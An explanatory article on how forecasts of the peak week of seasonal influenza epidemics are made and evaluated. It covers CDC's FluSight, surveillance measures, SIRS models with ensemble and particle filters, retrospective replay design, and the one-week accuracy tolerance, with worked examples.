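# Evaluating forecasts of when an epidemic will peak

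## What is a peak-timing forecast, and what is it compared with?

A peak-timing forecast is a prediction of the week in which an epidemic will reach its highest level. Researchers have made such forecasts for dengue and other diseases, but much of the work concerns seasonal influenza in the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a yearly flu forecasting exercise, now called FluSight, since 2013. Roughly 30 teams submitted forecasts each week during the 2025–26 season.

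Influenza activity in the United States usually begins to increase in October, most often peaks between December and February, and can stay high into May, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. Plotted week by week, it forms an epidemic curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, before reaching a peak and declining. CDC reported that clinical laboratories found influenza in 0.5% of the samples they tested at the start of October 2025, 1.1% four weeks later, 8.0% four weeks after that, and 31.7% in the last full week of December.

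The date of the peak varies from year to year. Budd (2026), in *Influenza Activity in the United States*, found that five seasons (23%) between 1997–98 and the COVID-19 pandemic peaked in November or December. Since the pandemic, three of five seasons have peaked in December. Some epidemic curves also have more than one peak. Several Arizona cities had an outbreak of one influenza strain in 2010–11 and then an outbreak of another that was as large or larger.

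### Peak week, peak intensity and lead time

Influenza surveillance uses epidemic weeks, which run from Sunday to Saturday and are numbered within each calendar year. A season starts in week 40, around the beginning of October, and ends in week 39 of the following year. Week 1 therefore comes in the middle of a season, after week 52 or, in some years, week 53.

The table below shows the middle of the curve for an invented season. Its values are the percentage of doctor visits that were for an influenza-like illness. The last column holds a forecast made from the data up to week 50.

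| Week | Observed (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 2.6 | |
| 50 | 3.4 | |
| 51 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 52 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The peak week is the week with the highest observed value, here week 1, and the peak intensity is the value in that week, 6.8%. CDC's *Forecast Targets*, the rules for the 2015–16 exercise, defined both terms this way. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) gives the same definitions in symbols. If Y<sub>t</sub> is the value in week t, the peak intensity is the maximum of Y<sub>t</sub> over the season, and the peak timing is the set of weeks in which Y<sub>t</sub> equals that maximum.

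The observed peak has to be a set of weeks because weeks can tie. In the region made up of New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, the share of visits for influenza-like illness reached the same top value in weeks 4, 5 and 7 of 2025. Under the rules in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, organizers do not score peak-week forecasts for a place where the highest weeks tie, though they expect ties to occur rarely, if at all.

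Nobody can be certain of the peak week when it happens. An observer in week 1 of the invented season would see a rising curve, and even the lower figure for week 2 would not rule out a second, higher peak in February. CDC therefore asks teams to keep submitting peak forecasts until the season ends, even after the peak seems to have passed.

The forecast week is the last week whose data the forecaster uses, week 50 in the example. Lead time is the number of weeks from the forecast week to either the observed peak or the forecast peak. In the example, the lead time is three weeks to the observed peak and four weeks to the forecast peak in week 2. Only the lead time to the forecast peak is known when the forecast comes out.

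A health department gets less warning than either number, because data take time to arrive. In *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019) described the timetable then in use, in which CDC published the data for week 50 in week 51 and teams made their forecasts from them in week 52. On that timetable, the invented forecast would have appeared one week before the observed peak. The schedule for 2025–26 was tighter, with CDC releasing hospital data for the preceding week on Wednesdays and forecasts due the same night.

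### The surveillance measures

No one counts every influenza infection, so researchers always identify the peak from an indirect measure. The US forecasting exercises have mainly used two such measures, and those outside the exercises often use a third.

Influenza-like illness (ILI) is the oldest of these measures. About 4,000 clinics and other outpatient providers belong to a CDC network called ILINet. Each week they report how many patients they saw and how many had a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) and a cough or sore throat. CDC calculates the percentage of visits that were for ILI, weighting each state by its population. Until 2021 the definition excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than influenza, and studies from before then use that narrower definition. Under either definition, ILI includes visits due to other respiratory viruses. The percentage also depends on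 who goes to the doctor, so it is not a rate of infection in the population.

To try to exclude illness caused by other viruses, researchers calculate ILI+ by multiplying the ILI percentage by the share of laboratory samples that test positive for influenza. According to the figures first published in CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*, ILI accounted for 8.2% of outpatient visits in the week ending December 27, 2025, and 32.9% of samples in clinical laboratories were positive. ILI+ was therefore 0.082 × 0.329 = 0.027, or about 2.7 influenza patients per 100 visits. *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* also reports ILI+ per 100 visits, while other studies use a scale of 100,000. ILI+ is an estimate, since the patients whom doctors choose to test may differ from the rest.

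*Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza* (Yang, Karspeck and Shaman, 2014) calculated ILI+ for single cities by multiplying each city's ILI estimate from Google Flu Trends by the share of positive samples in the surrounding region. Google Flu Trends, now discontinued, estimated illness from web searches, so an "observed" peak in the paper is partly the output of another statistical model.

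Laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions are the current standard. Federal rules require hospitals to report each week how many patients they admitted who had a positive influenza test at admission or in the 14 days before. This measure leaves out mild cases but does not mix influenza with other infections. FluSight judged forecasts against influenza-like illness from 2014–15 to 2019–20 and has used hospital admissions since 2021–22 (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention's FluSight*). A team's record from the earlier period therefore shows how well it forecast a different quantity from the one used today.

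The date of an epidemic's peak can depend on the measure used. In the national data for 2024–25, the share of positive laboratory samples peaked in week 5 and ILI peaked in week 6, according to CDC's *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season*. The gap was much larger in the Mountain region and the Pacific Northwest, where ILI peaked in the week ending December 28 and the share of positive samples peaked in early February. A forecast of the last week of December for either region would have been right for ILI but more than a month early for positive samples.

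### Why health officials want the peak week

CDC gave two reasons for including the peak week in its 2015–16 exercise. Vaccination campaigns do the most good before most of the illness occurs, so an early estimate of the peak helps officials plan and time them. Hospitals and pharmacies can expect a surge of patients in the weeks around the peak and need to have staff and supplies ready. CDC now lists similar uses for influenza forecasts in general: placing health care staff and hospital beds, allocating antiviral drugs, and reminding people to get vaccinated before an expected rise.

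How much officials rely on forecasts is less clear. Lutz and colleagues, several of whom worked at CDC or in state and local health departments, reported that the agency used them in weekly summaries for its leadership and in public messages about the timing of the season, but acknowledged that there were no quantitative data on how others used them. The stated uses suggest how much accuracy matters. A hospital arranging extra shifts could probably tolerate a one-week error, but a five-week error would put the shifts in the wrong month.

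### One week or a probability for each week

The simplest peak-timing forecast names a single week. It is easy to communicate and check, but it leaves out how sure the forecaster is. The alternative is to give every week of the season a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the invented season, a forecaster working from week 50 might have given 0.15 to week 52, 0.30 to week 1, 0.40 to week 2 and 0.15 to week 3. Naming only the most probable week, week 2, would have been wrong, but the full forecast gave a 30% chance to week 1, when the peak came.

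Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025) contains both forms of forecast. Metaculus is a website that pools the predictions of human forecasters. In October 2025 they considered the week of January 4 the most likely one for the influenza peak, but they gave a 30% probability to a peak in February or March. Activity peaked in late December. A hospital manager who had seen only the single week would not have known about the forecasters' doubts, though these were largely about a later peak rather than an earlier one.

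There is more than one way to reduce a set of probabilities to a single week. Yang and colleagues took the week that their simulations predicted most often. Others might take the average, which can be badly wrong when the probabilities cluster around two separate values. Lauer and colleagues make this point about the size of an outbreak, and it also applies to timing. If a forecaster expects the peak either at the end of December or in the middle of February, the average falls in late January, when the forecaster does not expect a peak.

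### Retrospective and real-time forecasts

A real-time forecast comes out during the season, before the outcome is known. For instance, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups on November 11, 2026. The combined forecast was that hospitals would probably report between 8,300 and 34,400 flu admissions in the week ending November 28.

A retrospective forecast concerns a season that is already over. The researcher picks a past week and forecasts the rest of the season using only data from that week and earlier. Researchers can test a method on many seasons at once this way. Yang and colleagues used seven seasons in 115 US cities, which would have taken seven years to collect in real time. Retrospective forecasts are somewhat less realistic than real-time ones, partly because surveillance agencies revise their figures after first publishing them.

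Real-time forecasts can affect the outbreak they predict, which Lauer and colleagues call a feedback loop. If a forecast of a large outbreak leads officials to act, and their action changes the course of the outbreak, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Retrospective forecasts do not have this problem because they are made after the season has ended.

### The SIRS model

Some forecasters predict the peak week by fitting statistical patterns to past seasons, some use machine learning, and some simulate the spread of infection. Yang and colleagues used a susceptible-infectious-recovered-susceptible (SIRS) model for their simulation, a type used repeatedly in research on retrospective peak forecasts.

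The model divides a population into three groups: susceptible, infectious and recovered. Susceptible people catch influenza through contact with infectious people, who recover after a few days and become immune. Recovered people slowly lose their immunity and become susceptible again, which is why the name has a second S. Travelers also bring in a small number of infections from outside. In one artificial season that Yang and colleagues generated to check their methods, people stayed infectious for 2.27 days on average and immune for 3.86 years.

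The epidemic peaks in this model because infections reduce the number of susceptible people. Suppose one infectious person would infect two others if everybody were susceptible, which means the basic reproductive number is 2. If only 60% of people are susceptible, the same person infects 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 others, and the outbreak grows. When the susceptible share falls to 50%, each case leads to one more, and the number of infectious people stops rising. Below 50%, it declines. Ignoring travelers, the peak comes when the susceptible share drops to 1 divided by the basic reproductive number.

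In the version that Yang and colleagues used, the reproductive number also rises when the air is dry, in line with laboratory experiments on how long the virus survives. This helps the model produce winter epidemics. The model assumes that everyone in a city is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is untrue of schoolchildren and pensioners.

The timing of the peak depends on quantities that nobody can observe directly, especially how many people are susceptible in autumn and how easily that year's strain spreads. Researchers therefore run hundreds or thousands of simulations with different starting values and use an algorithm called a filter to correct them as each week's data come in. They then run each simulation to the end of the season and record the week in which its curve is highest.

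An evaluator can check whether such a forecast got the peak week right, or whether its whole curve was close to the observed one. The forecast in the table put the peak in week 2, one week late, but it was never more than 0.6 percentage points from the observed value. Another forecast might have correctly put the peak in week 1, but at a height of 11%. A hospital that planned by it would have scheduled far too many extra staff, though in the correct week.

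## How is a past season replayed week by week?

To replay a past season, a researcher makes a retrospective forecast from an early week, then adds the next week of data and forecasts again, and repeats this through the season.

Most of the studies discussed here follow a procedure that Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck introduced in *Forecasting seasonal outbreaks of influenza* (2012). They combined a SIRS model with a type of filter that weather forecasters use. According to *Flu outbreaks predicted with weather forecast techniques*, an announcement by UCAR, which runs the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, they replayed the New York City winters from 2003–04 to 2008–09 using estimates of illness from web searches, and reported that they could predict the peak more than seven weeks before it came. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Weather Models and Google Could Help Forecast Flu Season*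 quoted their conclusion that real-time forecasts could do the same.

The evidence for this was thin because it came from one city and at most six winters, all already over. Nsoesie, Mararthe and Brownstein (2013), in *Forecasting Peaks of Seasonal Influenza Epidemics*, summarized the result more cautiously, writing that the method could forecast peaks about seven weeks ahead in some cases. Shaman and Karspeck themselves, writing with Lipsitch (2012) in *Week 49 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, a real-time forecast from December 2012, noted that the method worked well for some cities and poorly for others. They could not tell whether the cities really differed, because each had too few years of data.

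The same document shows how much a long-range forecast can change. The forecast based on data up to week 47 put New York City's peak six or seven weeks away, in week 1 or 2, with an estimated 40–50% chance of being right to within a week. The next week's forecast put the peak in week 52 or week 1, and the one after that put it in week 51.

### The procedure step by step

Yang and colleagues' 2014 comparison of six filters is a good example of the procedure because it applied the same steps, described below, to many cities and seasons.

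1. At week 40, the researchers start a large number of simulations. Each one has its own random values for the number of susceptible people, the number of infectious people and the model's parameters, such as how long people stay infectious.
2. They run every simulation forward by one week, which produces a range of predictions for that week's ILI+. The filter then uses the observed ILI+ to correct the simulations.
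3. They repeat this cycle of prediction and correction until they reach the forecast week. This is the training period, and it covers between 3 and 28 weekly observations.
4. From there they run the simulations to week 39 of the next year without any further correction, and record the week in which each one peaks.

The shortest training period covers weeks 40 to 42, and the longest ends in week 15, around the middle of April. That makes 26 forecasts per season. In the invented season from the previous section, the forecast made from data through week 50 would be the ninth and would use 11 weeks of training data.

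Because the starting values are random, two runs on the same data can give different forecasts. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated every forecast five times. Some of the filters were too slow for more repeats.

The starting values are random only within limits. In a later study with a very similar design, *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions*, Shaman and Kandula (2015) drew the infectious period from between 1.5 and 7 days and the duration of immunity from between 1 and 10 years. For the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, they ran 100,000 simulations of 31 years each, using New York State's humidity, and took the values on October 1, so that the forecasts began from conditions that were plausible for early autumn under the model.

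A run produces hundreds or thousands of predicted peak weeks, one for each simulation, and Yang and colleagues took the most common. Shaman and Kandula instead averaged the simulated curves and took the week in which the average was highest. The two methods can disagree. Suppose there are only three simulations. One reaches 9% in week 52, then falls to 5% in week 1 and 3% in week 2. The other two rise from 3% to 4% to 5% over the same three weeks. The most common peak week is week 2, but the average curve is highest in week 52, at 5%, because the one early epidemic is so large.

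### The model's equations

The SIRS model consists of two equations, one for the number of susceptible people, S, and one for the number of infectious people, I:

dS/dt = (N − S − I)/L − β(t)·I·S/N − α

dI/dt = β(t)·I·S/N − I/D + α

N is the size of the population, and everyone who is neither susceptible nor infectious has recovered and is immune. L is the average duration of immunity, so the first term of the first equation is the number of people who lose their immunity each day. The term β(t)·I·S/N is the number of new infections each day, which depends on how many people are infectious, what share of the population is susceptible and how easily the virus spreads at time t. D is the average infectious period, so I/D people recover each day. α is the number of infections that travelers bring in each day. *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical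 countries* used the same equations for countries in temperate regions and set α to 0.1 per day, or one imported case every ten days.

For example, a population of 100,000 might have 60,000 susceptible people and 100 infectious people, with an infectious period of 2.5 days and a basic reproductive number of 2. The transmission rate β is the reproductive number divided by the infectious period, or 0.8 per day. In one day, 0.8 × 100 × 0.6 = 48 people will be infected and 100/2.5 = 40 will recover, so the number of infectious people will grow by about 8. If immunity lasts four years, about 27 people will become susceptible again that day, too few to replace the 48 infected.

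Humidity enters through the basic reproductive number:

R<sub>0</sub>(t) = R<sub>0min</sub> + (R<sub>0max</sub> − R<sub>0min</sub>)·e<sup>−180·q(t)</sup>

Here q(t) is the specific humidity, the mass of water vapor per unit mass of air. In the artificial season that Yang and colleagues generated, R<sub>0max</sub> was 3.79 and R<sub>0min</sub> was 0.97. These values give a reproductive number of about 2.9 on a dry winter day with 2 grams of water vapor per kilogram of air, and 1.3 on a humid day with 12 grams. The constant 180 comes from laboratory measurements of how long the virus survives rather than from fitting past epidemics.

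The equations describe infections per head of population, but ILI+ measures influenza patients per doctor visit. Researchers convert between the two with a scaling factor. They cannot measure this factor directly because it depends on how likely people with influenza are to seek care compared with everyone else.

### How the filter corrects the simulations

The correction in step 2 is a compromise between the simulations and the new observation, and the more certain of the two gets more weight. Suppose that the simulations predict an ILI+ of 400 per 100,000 visits on average, with a variance of 10,000, and that the observed value is 500, with an error variance of 5,000. The weight on the observation, known as the Kalman gain, is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the two variances:

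K = 10,000 / (10,000 + 5,000) = 2/3

Corrected mean = 400 + 2/3 × (500 − 400) = 467

Corrected variance = (1 − 2/3) × 10,000 = 3,333

The corrected estimate is closer to the observation than to the prediction because the observation was more precise. It is also more certain than either one alone.

The spread of the simulations gives the prediction's variance, but the researchers have to assume the observation's error variance. Yang and colleagues made it larger when average ILI+ over the previous three weeks was higher. Assuming an error variance of 20,000 instead of 5,000 would reduce the weight on the observation to 1/3 and the corrected mean to 433.

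The filter also has to correct quantities that nobody observes, such as the number of susceptible people, using how they vary with predicted ILI+ across the simulations. If simulations with a higher R<sub>0max</sub> tend to predict a higher ILI+, then an unexpectedly high observation suggests that R<sub>0max</sub> is higher than the simulations' average. The correction to R<sub>0max</sub> is the correction to ILI+ multiplied by the covariance between R<sub>0max</sub> and predicted ILI+, then divided by the variance of predicted ILI+. In the example, a covariance of 15 gives a correction of 15/10,000 × 67 = 0.1, which would raise an average R<sub>0max</sub> of 2.5 to 2.6. Such corrections allow a few weeks of data in November to change a forecast for January.

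The simulations can become too similar to one another. If their variance in the example had fallen to 500, the weight on the observation would be only 0.09, and an observation of 500 would move the mean only from 400 to 409. The simulations could then drift away from the real epidemic while their narrow spread suggested high certainty. To prevent this, Shaman and Kandula widened the spread slightly after each weekly correction.

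### Ensemble filters and particle filters

Yang and colleagues tested three ensemble filters, which use the correction just described or a variant of it, and three particle filters. An ensemble filter changes the values in every simulation. The ensemble adjustment Kalman filter moves each simulation by a fixed rule that produces exactly the corrected mean and variance. In the example, simulations that predicted 300 and 500 would move to 409 and 524. The ensemble Kalman filter adds random noise to the observation before the correction. Both filters assume that the predictions follow a bell curve, but the third ensemble filter, the rank histogram filter, does not.

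A particle filter changes the weight given to each simulation but not the simulation itself. With an observation of 500 and an error variance of 5,000, a simulation that predicted 550 gets about twice the weight of one that predicted 400. When too few simulations carry most of the weight, the basic particle filter discards the unlikely ones, copies the likely ones and varies the copies slightly. The other two particle filters go through all the observations up to the forecast week many times, searching for parameter values that fit the whole record.

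Particle filters mostly select among existing simulations, so they need many simulations to ensure that some are close to the truth. Yang and colleagues used 10,000 simulations for each particle filter and 300 for each ensemble filter.

### How many forecasts were there?

The paper covers 115 cities, seven seasons, six filters and five repeats, which should make 24,150 runs, but Yang and colleagues reported 21,750. That total is consistent with the 565,500 forecasts they reported, which is exactly 26 per run. With six filters and five repeats, 21,750 runs correspond to 725 combinations of city and season, 80 fewer than the full 805.

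Missing data probably explain the difference. Yang and Shaman (2014) used the same cities and filters in *A simple modification for improving inference of non-linear dynamical systems*, where the number of cities varied from 66 to 115 a year, depending on whether ILI estimates were available. A single year with 66 cities would account for 49 of the missing 80.

In the 21,750 runs, the filters received data from every week of the season, so the runs were not themselves forecasts. They tested how closely the model could reproduce the observed curve. The RMS errors in the paper's main table come from these runs, so they measure how well the filters fitted data they already had.

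The total of 565,500 also makes the test look larger than it was. Each filter produced 94,250 forecasts, but only 18,850 of them differed in more than their random numbers. Many of the 18,850 were forecasts of the same epidemic made a week apart. Cities in the same region also shared the laboratory results used to calculate their ILI+, and influenza often reaches neighboring cities at similar times. A method that happened to suit two or three of the seven winters could therefore have scored well on thousands of forecasts.

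### Keeping later information out

A replay is a fair test only if the forecast uses nothing that was unavailable in the forecast week. The most obvious thing to withhold is the surveillance data from the rest of the season. Yang and colleagues had to cut the record off at the forecast week for the two filters that search the whole record. In the fitting runs, these filters had used the entire season.

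Data for earlier weeks can also contain later information. Surveillance agencies revise their figures, so the archived value for week 50 may differ from the one available at the time. Google's developers calibrated Google Flu Trends retrospectively against CDC's ILI data, so its estimate for an early season could reflect ILI figures that CDC published only later. This probably makes little difference to a city's peak week, but it means the replays used cleaner data than a forecaster would have had in 2003.

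Using recorded weather can also give a replayed forecast information that was not available at the time. The model needs a humidity value for every day until the end of the season, and a forecaster in November would not have the values that weather stations later recorded for January. Shaman and Kandula instead used the average humidity for each day of the year, calculated from 1979 to 2002 because those years came before the first season they forecast.

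In *The use of ambient humidity conditions to improve influenza forecast*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2017) replayed ten seasons in 95 cities to compare forecasts based on recorded humidity with forecasts based on average humidity. The forecasts based on average humidity were generally better, by 4.4% for the peak week. But the researchers could learn this only by running the comparison, and other kinds of information from after the forecast date might well improve a replayed forecast.

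Information that enters through a method's settings is the hardest to keep out. Researchers have to choose the scaling factor, the number of simulations and the size of the observation error. If they try several values on past seasons, keep the best and report accuracy for the same seasons, they will overstate the method's accuracy, because a forecaster in the first of those seasons could not have known which value would work.

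In *Inference and forecast of H7N9 influenza in China, 2013 to 2015*, a study of human infections with a bird influenza virus, the researchers tried ten values of a scaling factor, from 100 to 1,000. They ranked the values by several kinds of error, including the error in the predicted peak week, and chose 300, which they used in all the forecasts they presented. With ten values and only five regional outbreaks to forecast, one value could easily have ranked first by luck.

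Yang and Shaman's paper contains a milder case. They proposed changing the filters so that, every week, 2% of the simulations get a new number of susceptible people, which lets the filter respond if a second strain takes over. To choose the settings, they compared different versions on past outbreaks, including one in Phoenix in 2010–11 that had two peaks. They then tested the change on nine seasons, including 2010–11. The change helped five of the six filters significantly in that season, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the Phoenix outbreak had already been used to choose the settings. The effect on the overall result was probably small, since Phoenix was one of many cities and the change helped even more in 2012–13.

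The usual solution is to choose settings using some seasons and report results for others. When Nsoesie and colleagues forecast influenza in Seattle, they used the 2004–05 season to choose one setting, the number of people infected at the start of a simulation, and reported results for 2007–08 and 2012–13. Whole seasons should be kept separate. If a researcher splits forecasts at random instead, a forecast for Dallas in week 50 may help to choose a setting that the researcher then tests on Houston in the same week.

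### Leaving out the pandemic

Yang and colleagues left out the 2008–09 and 2009–10 seasons because they wanted to study seasonal influenza, and a new influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009. Shaman and Kandula did the same. In their December 2012 forecast, Shaman and colleagues wrote that the pandemic years would have to "be handled separately in the future".

There are two good reasons for this. In an ordinary autumn, many people have some immunity from earlier seasons, and researchers choose the model's starting values accordingly, but far fewer people may be immune to a new virus. A pandemic may also peak before the first forecast, as it would have in 2009. Nsoesie and colleagues cite CDC reports that put that year's US peak in the second week of October, while the first forecast in Yang and colleagues' design uses data up to week 42, which ended on October 24.

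However, the exclusion removed two of only nine seasons from the test. It also means that the results do not apply to pandemics, when officials might want a forecast most. And the decision depends on hindsight, because nobody forecasting the winter peak in December 2008 could have known that a pandemic would begin the following spring. Yang and Shaman seem to have accepted this point, as they put the 2008–09 season back into their test and left out only the pandemic itself.

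Other researchers have avoided the problem in different ways. *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong* (Yang, Cowling and colleagues, 2015) replayed the whole period from January 1998 to December 2013, including the pandemic. Influenza can spread at any time of year in Hong Kong, so an October start would have made little sense there. *Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model* did leave out seasons, but by a rule that a forecaster could apply at the time, without knowing how the season ended. The study forecast a type of influenza only once more than 10% of samples had tested positive for it for three weeks in a row in at least four of twelve countries. A rule like this still limits what the test covers.

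### When should the replay start?

Replaying a season requires choosing the week in which the filter begins to use data and the week of the first forecast. Yang and colleagues started the filter in week 40, because there is usually little influenza before then, and made their first forecast only two weeks later.

These early forecasts were often meaningless. Yang and colleagues found many cases in which the simulations put the peak in the week the forecast was made. More than half came from the first eight forecasts of the season, when the filter had too little data and the outbreak had not begun. The researchers considered these forecasts an artifact and excluded all forecasts of a peak in the current week when they analyzed accuracy by lead time, including any that correctly identified the peak as it happened.

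Shaman and Kandula also started the filter in week 40 but didn't forecast until week 45, in early November. *Influenza forecast optimization when using different surveillance data types and geographic scale* used the same two starting points. This gives the filter six weeks of data before its first forecast.

Nsoesie and colleagues waited even longer, making their first forecast in the last week of November with data that began in the first week of October. When they instead started forecasting in October, with data going back to August, accuracy did not improve and sometimes got worse. They thought illness outside the influenza season was probably the cause. Their method may have been especially sensitive to this because they fitted the transmission rate to the total number of cases so far, and any summer cases would have stayed in that total for the rest of the season.

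This finding comes from a few seasons in one city, and from a model that simulated individual people and their contacts, so it may not apply to SIRS models with filters. In their December 2012 forecast, Shaman and colleagues noted that the best starting point for New York City was week 32, in early August, which also suggests that the finding may not apply to those models.

The table compares the three designs that used week 40. The last forecast weeks shown are for a season in which the year has 52 weeks.

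| Study | First forecast week | Last forecast week | Forecasts per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 42 | 15 | 26 |
| Shaman and Kandula | 45 | 12 | 20 |
| *Influenza forecast optimization* | 45 | 13 | 21 |

All three continue long after most epidemics have peaked. Shaman and Kandula argued that this is necessary because a larger second peak may follow the first and a model may wrongly predict one. A forecast made in February that puts the peak in early January is useful if a hospital can correctly conclude from it that the worst is over.

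But forecasts made after the peak are also much easier, and there are many of them. In the invented season, which peaked in week 1, Yang and colleagues' design would produce 11 forecasts before the peak, one in the peak week and 14 afterwards. Shaman and Kandula's would produce 8, 1 and 11. In both designs, more than half the forecasts would come too late to warn anyone of the peak.

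## When does a predicted peak count as correct?

Most replay studies count a predicted peak as correct if it falls within a week of the observed peak. If p is the observed peak week and p̂ is the predicted one, the forecast is a hit when

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of forecasts. In the invented season, which peaked in week 1, a forecast of week 52, 1 or 2 would be a hit. CDC applied the same one-week margin in its first influenza exercise, in 2013–14.

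The subtraction works only if the evaluator numbers the weeks continuously through the new year, as Yang and colleagues did in their comparison of filters. The first week of January is then usually week 53, but it was week 54 in the 2003–04 season because 2003 had 53 weeks. An evaluator who missed the extra week would count a forecast of week 52 as one week away from a peak in the first week of 2004, when it was actually two weeks away.

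A similar rule applies to peak intensity. If h is the observed intensity and ĥ is the predicted one, the forecast is a hit when

|ĥ − h| ≤ 0.25 × h

Any forecast between 5.1% and 8.5% would count as correct for the invented season, which peaked at 6.8%. The tolerance is a percentage of the peak because peaks differ so much in size. Yang and colleagues found cities and seasons in which ILI+ peaked at two to four times the usual level.

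The tolerances vary from study to study. In *Retrospective Parameter Estimation and Forecast of Respiratory Syncytial Virus*, Reis and Shaman (2016) forecast ten past RSV seasons, using one pair of tolerances for their main results and a looser pair as a check. Yang and colleagues also used two standards in their study of Hong Kong.

| Study | Peak week | Peak intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Shaman and colleagues, humidity | within 1 week | within 25% |
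| *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries* | within 1 week | within 25% |
| Reis and Shaman, main rule | within 1 week | within 15% |
| Reis and Shaman, looser rule | within 2 weeks | within 25% |
| Yang and colleagues, Hong Kong, strict | exact week | within 20% |
| Yang and colleagues, Hong Kong, loose | within 1 week | within 50% |

Published summaries sometimes mix these standards. The Hong Kong study reported 37% accuracy for both timing and intensity when the predicted peak was one to three weeks away, but it used the loose standard for timing and the strict one for intensity, so the equal percentages don't mean the two were equally easy to forecast. Reis and Shaman's summary reported nearly 70% accuracy for intensity under their looser rule.

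In a place like Hong Kong, where epidemics can start at any time of year, the evaluator also has to decide which observed peak to compare with the forecast. Yang and colleagues compared forecasts made between epidemics with the next epidemic. They compared forecasts made during an epidemic with that epidemic, even when the model predicted a second one later.

### Reducing many simulations to one week

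Researchers have to reduce the simulations to one predicted week before they can apply the rule. In 2014, Yang and colleagues used the most common peak week among the simulations, but several later studies from the same group at Columbia University used the week when the average curve was highest. For their humidity study, Shaman and colleagues averaged twice, first across the simulations from each combination of model and filter, and then across all 16 combinations.

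The two methods can disagree even when all the simulated epidemics are the same size, which they were not in the earlier example. The table below shows ILI+ per 100 visits for ten simulations whose curves differ only in timing. Four peak in week 51, one in week 1, three in week 2 and two in week 3.

| Week | Four simulations | One simulation | Three simulations | Two simulations | Average of all ten |
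|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 51 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 52 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.9 |

In the simulations, the most common peak week is week 51, but the average curve has two humps and is highest in week 2. If the real epidemic peaks in week 3, the average curve gives a hit and the most common week misses by four weeks. A real peak in week 52 would reverse these results. The same simulations can therefore count as a hit or a miss, depending on how the researchers summarize them.

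Nsoesie and colleagues used the mean and median of the simulated peak weeks instead. In the example, the mean falls in week 1 and the median between weeks 1 and 2. The choice matters much less when the simulations agree, as they largely did in Nsoesie and colleagues' forecast of the 2007–08 season. By mid-January, the mean and median both matched the actual peak week, which was still five weeks away.

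When a rule accepts any guess within a fixed distance of the outcome, the guess with the best chance of a hit is the midpoint of the most probable interval of the accepted width, as the statistical theory paper *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains. This may not be the most probable single value. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) covers whole-number outcomes, such as weeks. With a tolerance of one week, the best choice is the middle of the three consecutive weeks with the highest total probability.

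If each simulation in the example is equally likely to be right, weeks 50 to 52 have a total probability of 40% and weeks 1 to 3 have 60%, so week 2 is the best guess when a prediction can be off by one week. Week 51 is the most common peak week only because the later peaks are spread over three neighboring weeks. Predicting the most common week is the best strategy when only the exact week counts. A study that does this but allows a week either side may score fewer hits than it could have with the same simulations. The average curve gives the best guess here, but it isn't guaranteed to in other cases.

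The average curve is a poor guide to intensity. All ten simulations peak at 6, but their average peaks at only 3.4. If the real epidemic also peaks at 6, every simulation has the right height, but the forecast from the average curve is 43% too low and fails the 25% rule.

In *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) described the same problem with medians and percentiles calculated separately for each day. They imagined an island whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. The daily summary suggests a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infected people, but every simulation peaks above 4,000. The problem also occurred in real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in Denmark, where 67% of the peaks in one set of 500 simulations were above the 75th percentile for their day. Forecasters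 can avoid this by recording each simulation's peak height and then summarizing those heights.

### Why allow a week either side?

One reason for the tolerance is that surveillance data are weekly. Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) note in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* that researchers usually prefer weekly figures because they average out the noise in daily counts. But weekly figures put a peak on Saturday and a peak the next day in different weeks, so requiring the exact week would treat that one-day difference as an error.

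Weekly figures are also noisy. In the invented season, the value was 6.8% in week 1 and 6.3% in week 2. Suppose these were the true values and each week's published figure had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The difference between the two published figures would then have a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2 = 0.57 percentage points, and week 2 would appear higher than week 1 about 19% of the time. In those cases, an exact-week rule would count a forecast that named the true peak week as wrong. This happens more often when the top of the curve is flatter.

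*Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* used a statistical model to estimate when COVID-19 peaked in US states in the spring and summer of 2020, and how uncertain each date was. A one-week tolerance is cruder, since it is the same for sharp and flat peaks, but it is much easier to apply and explain.

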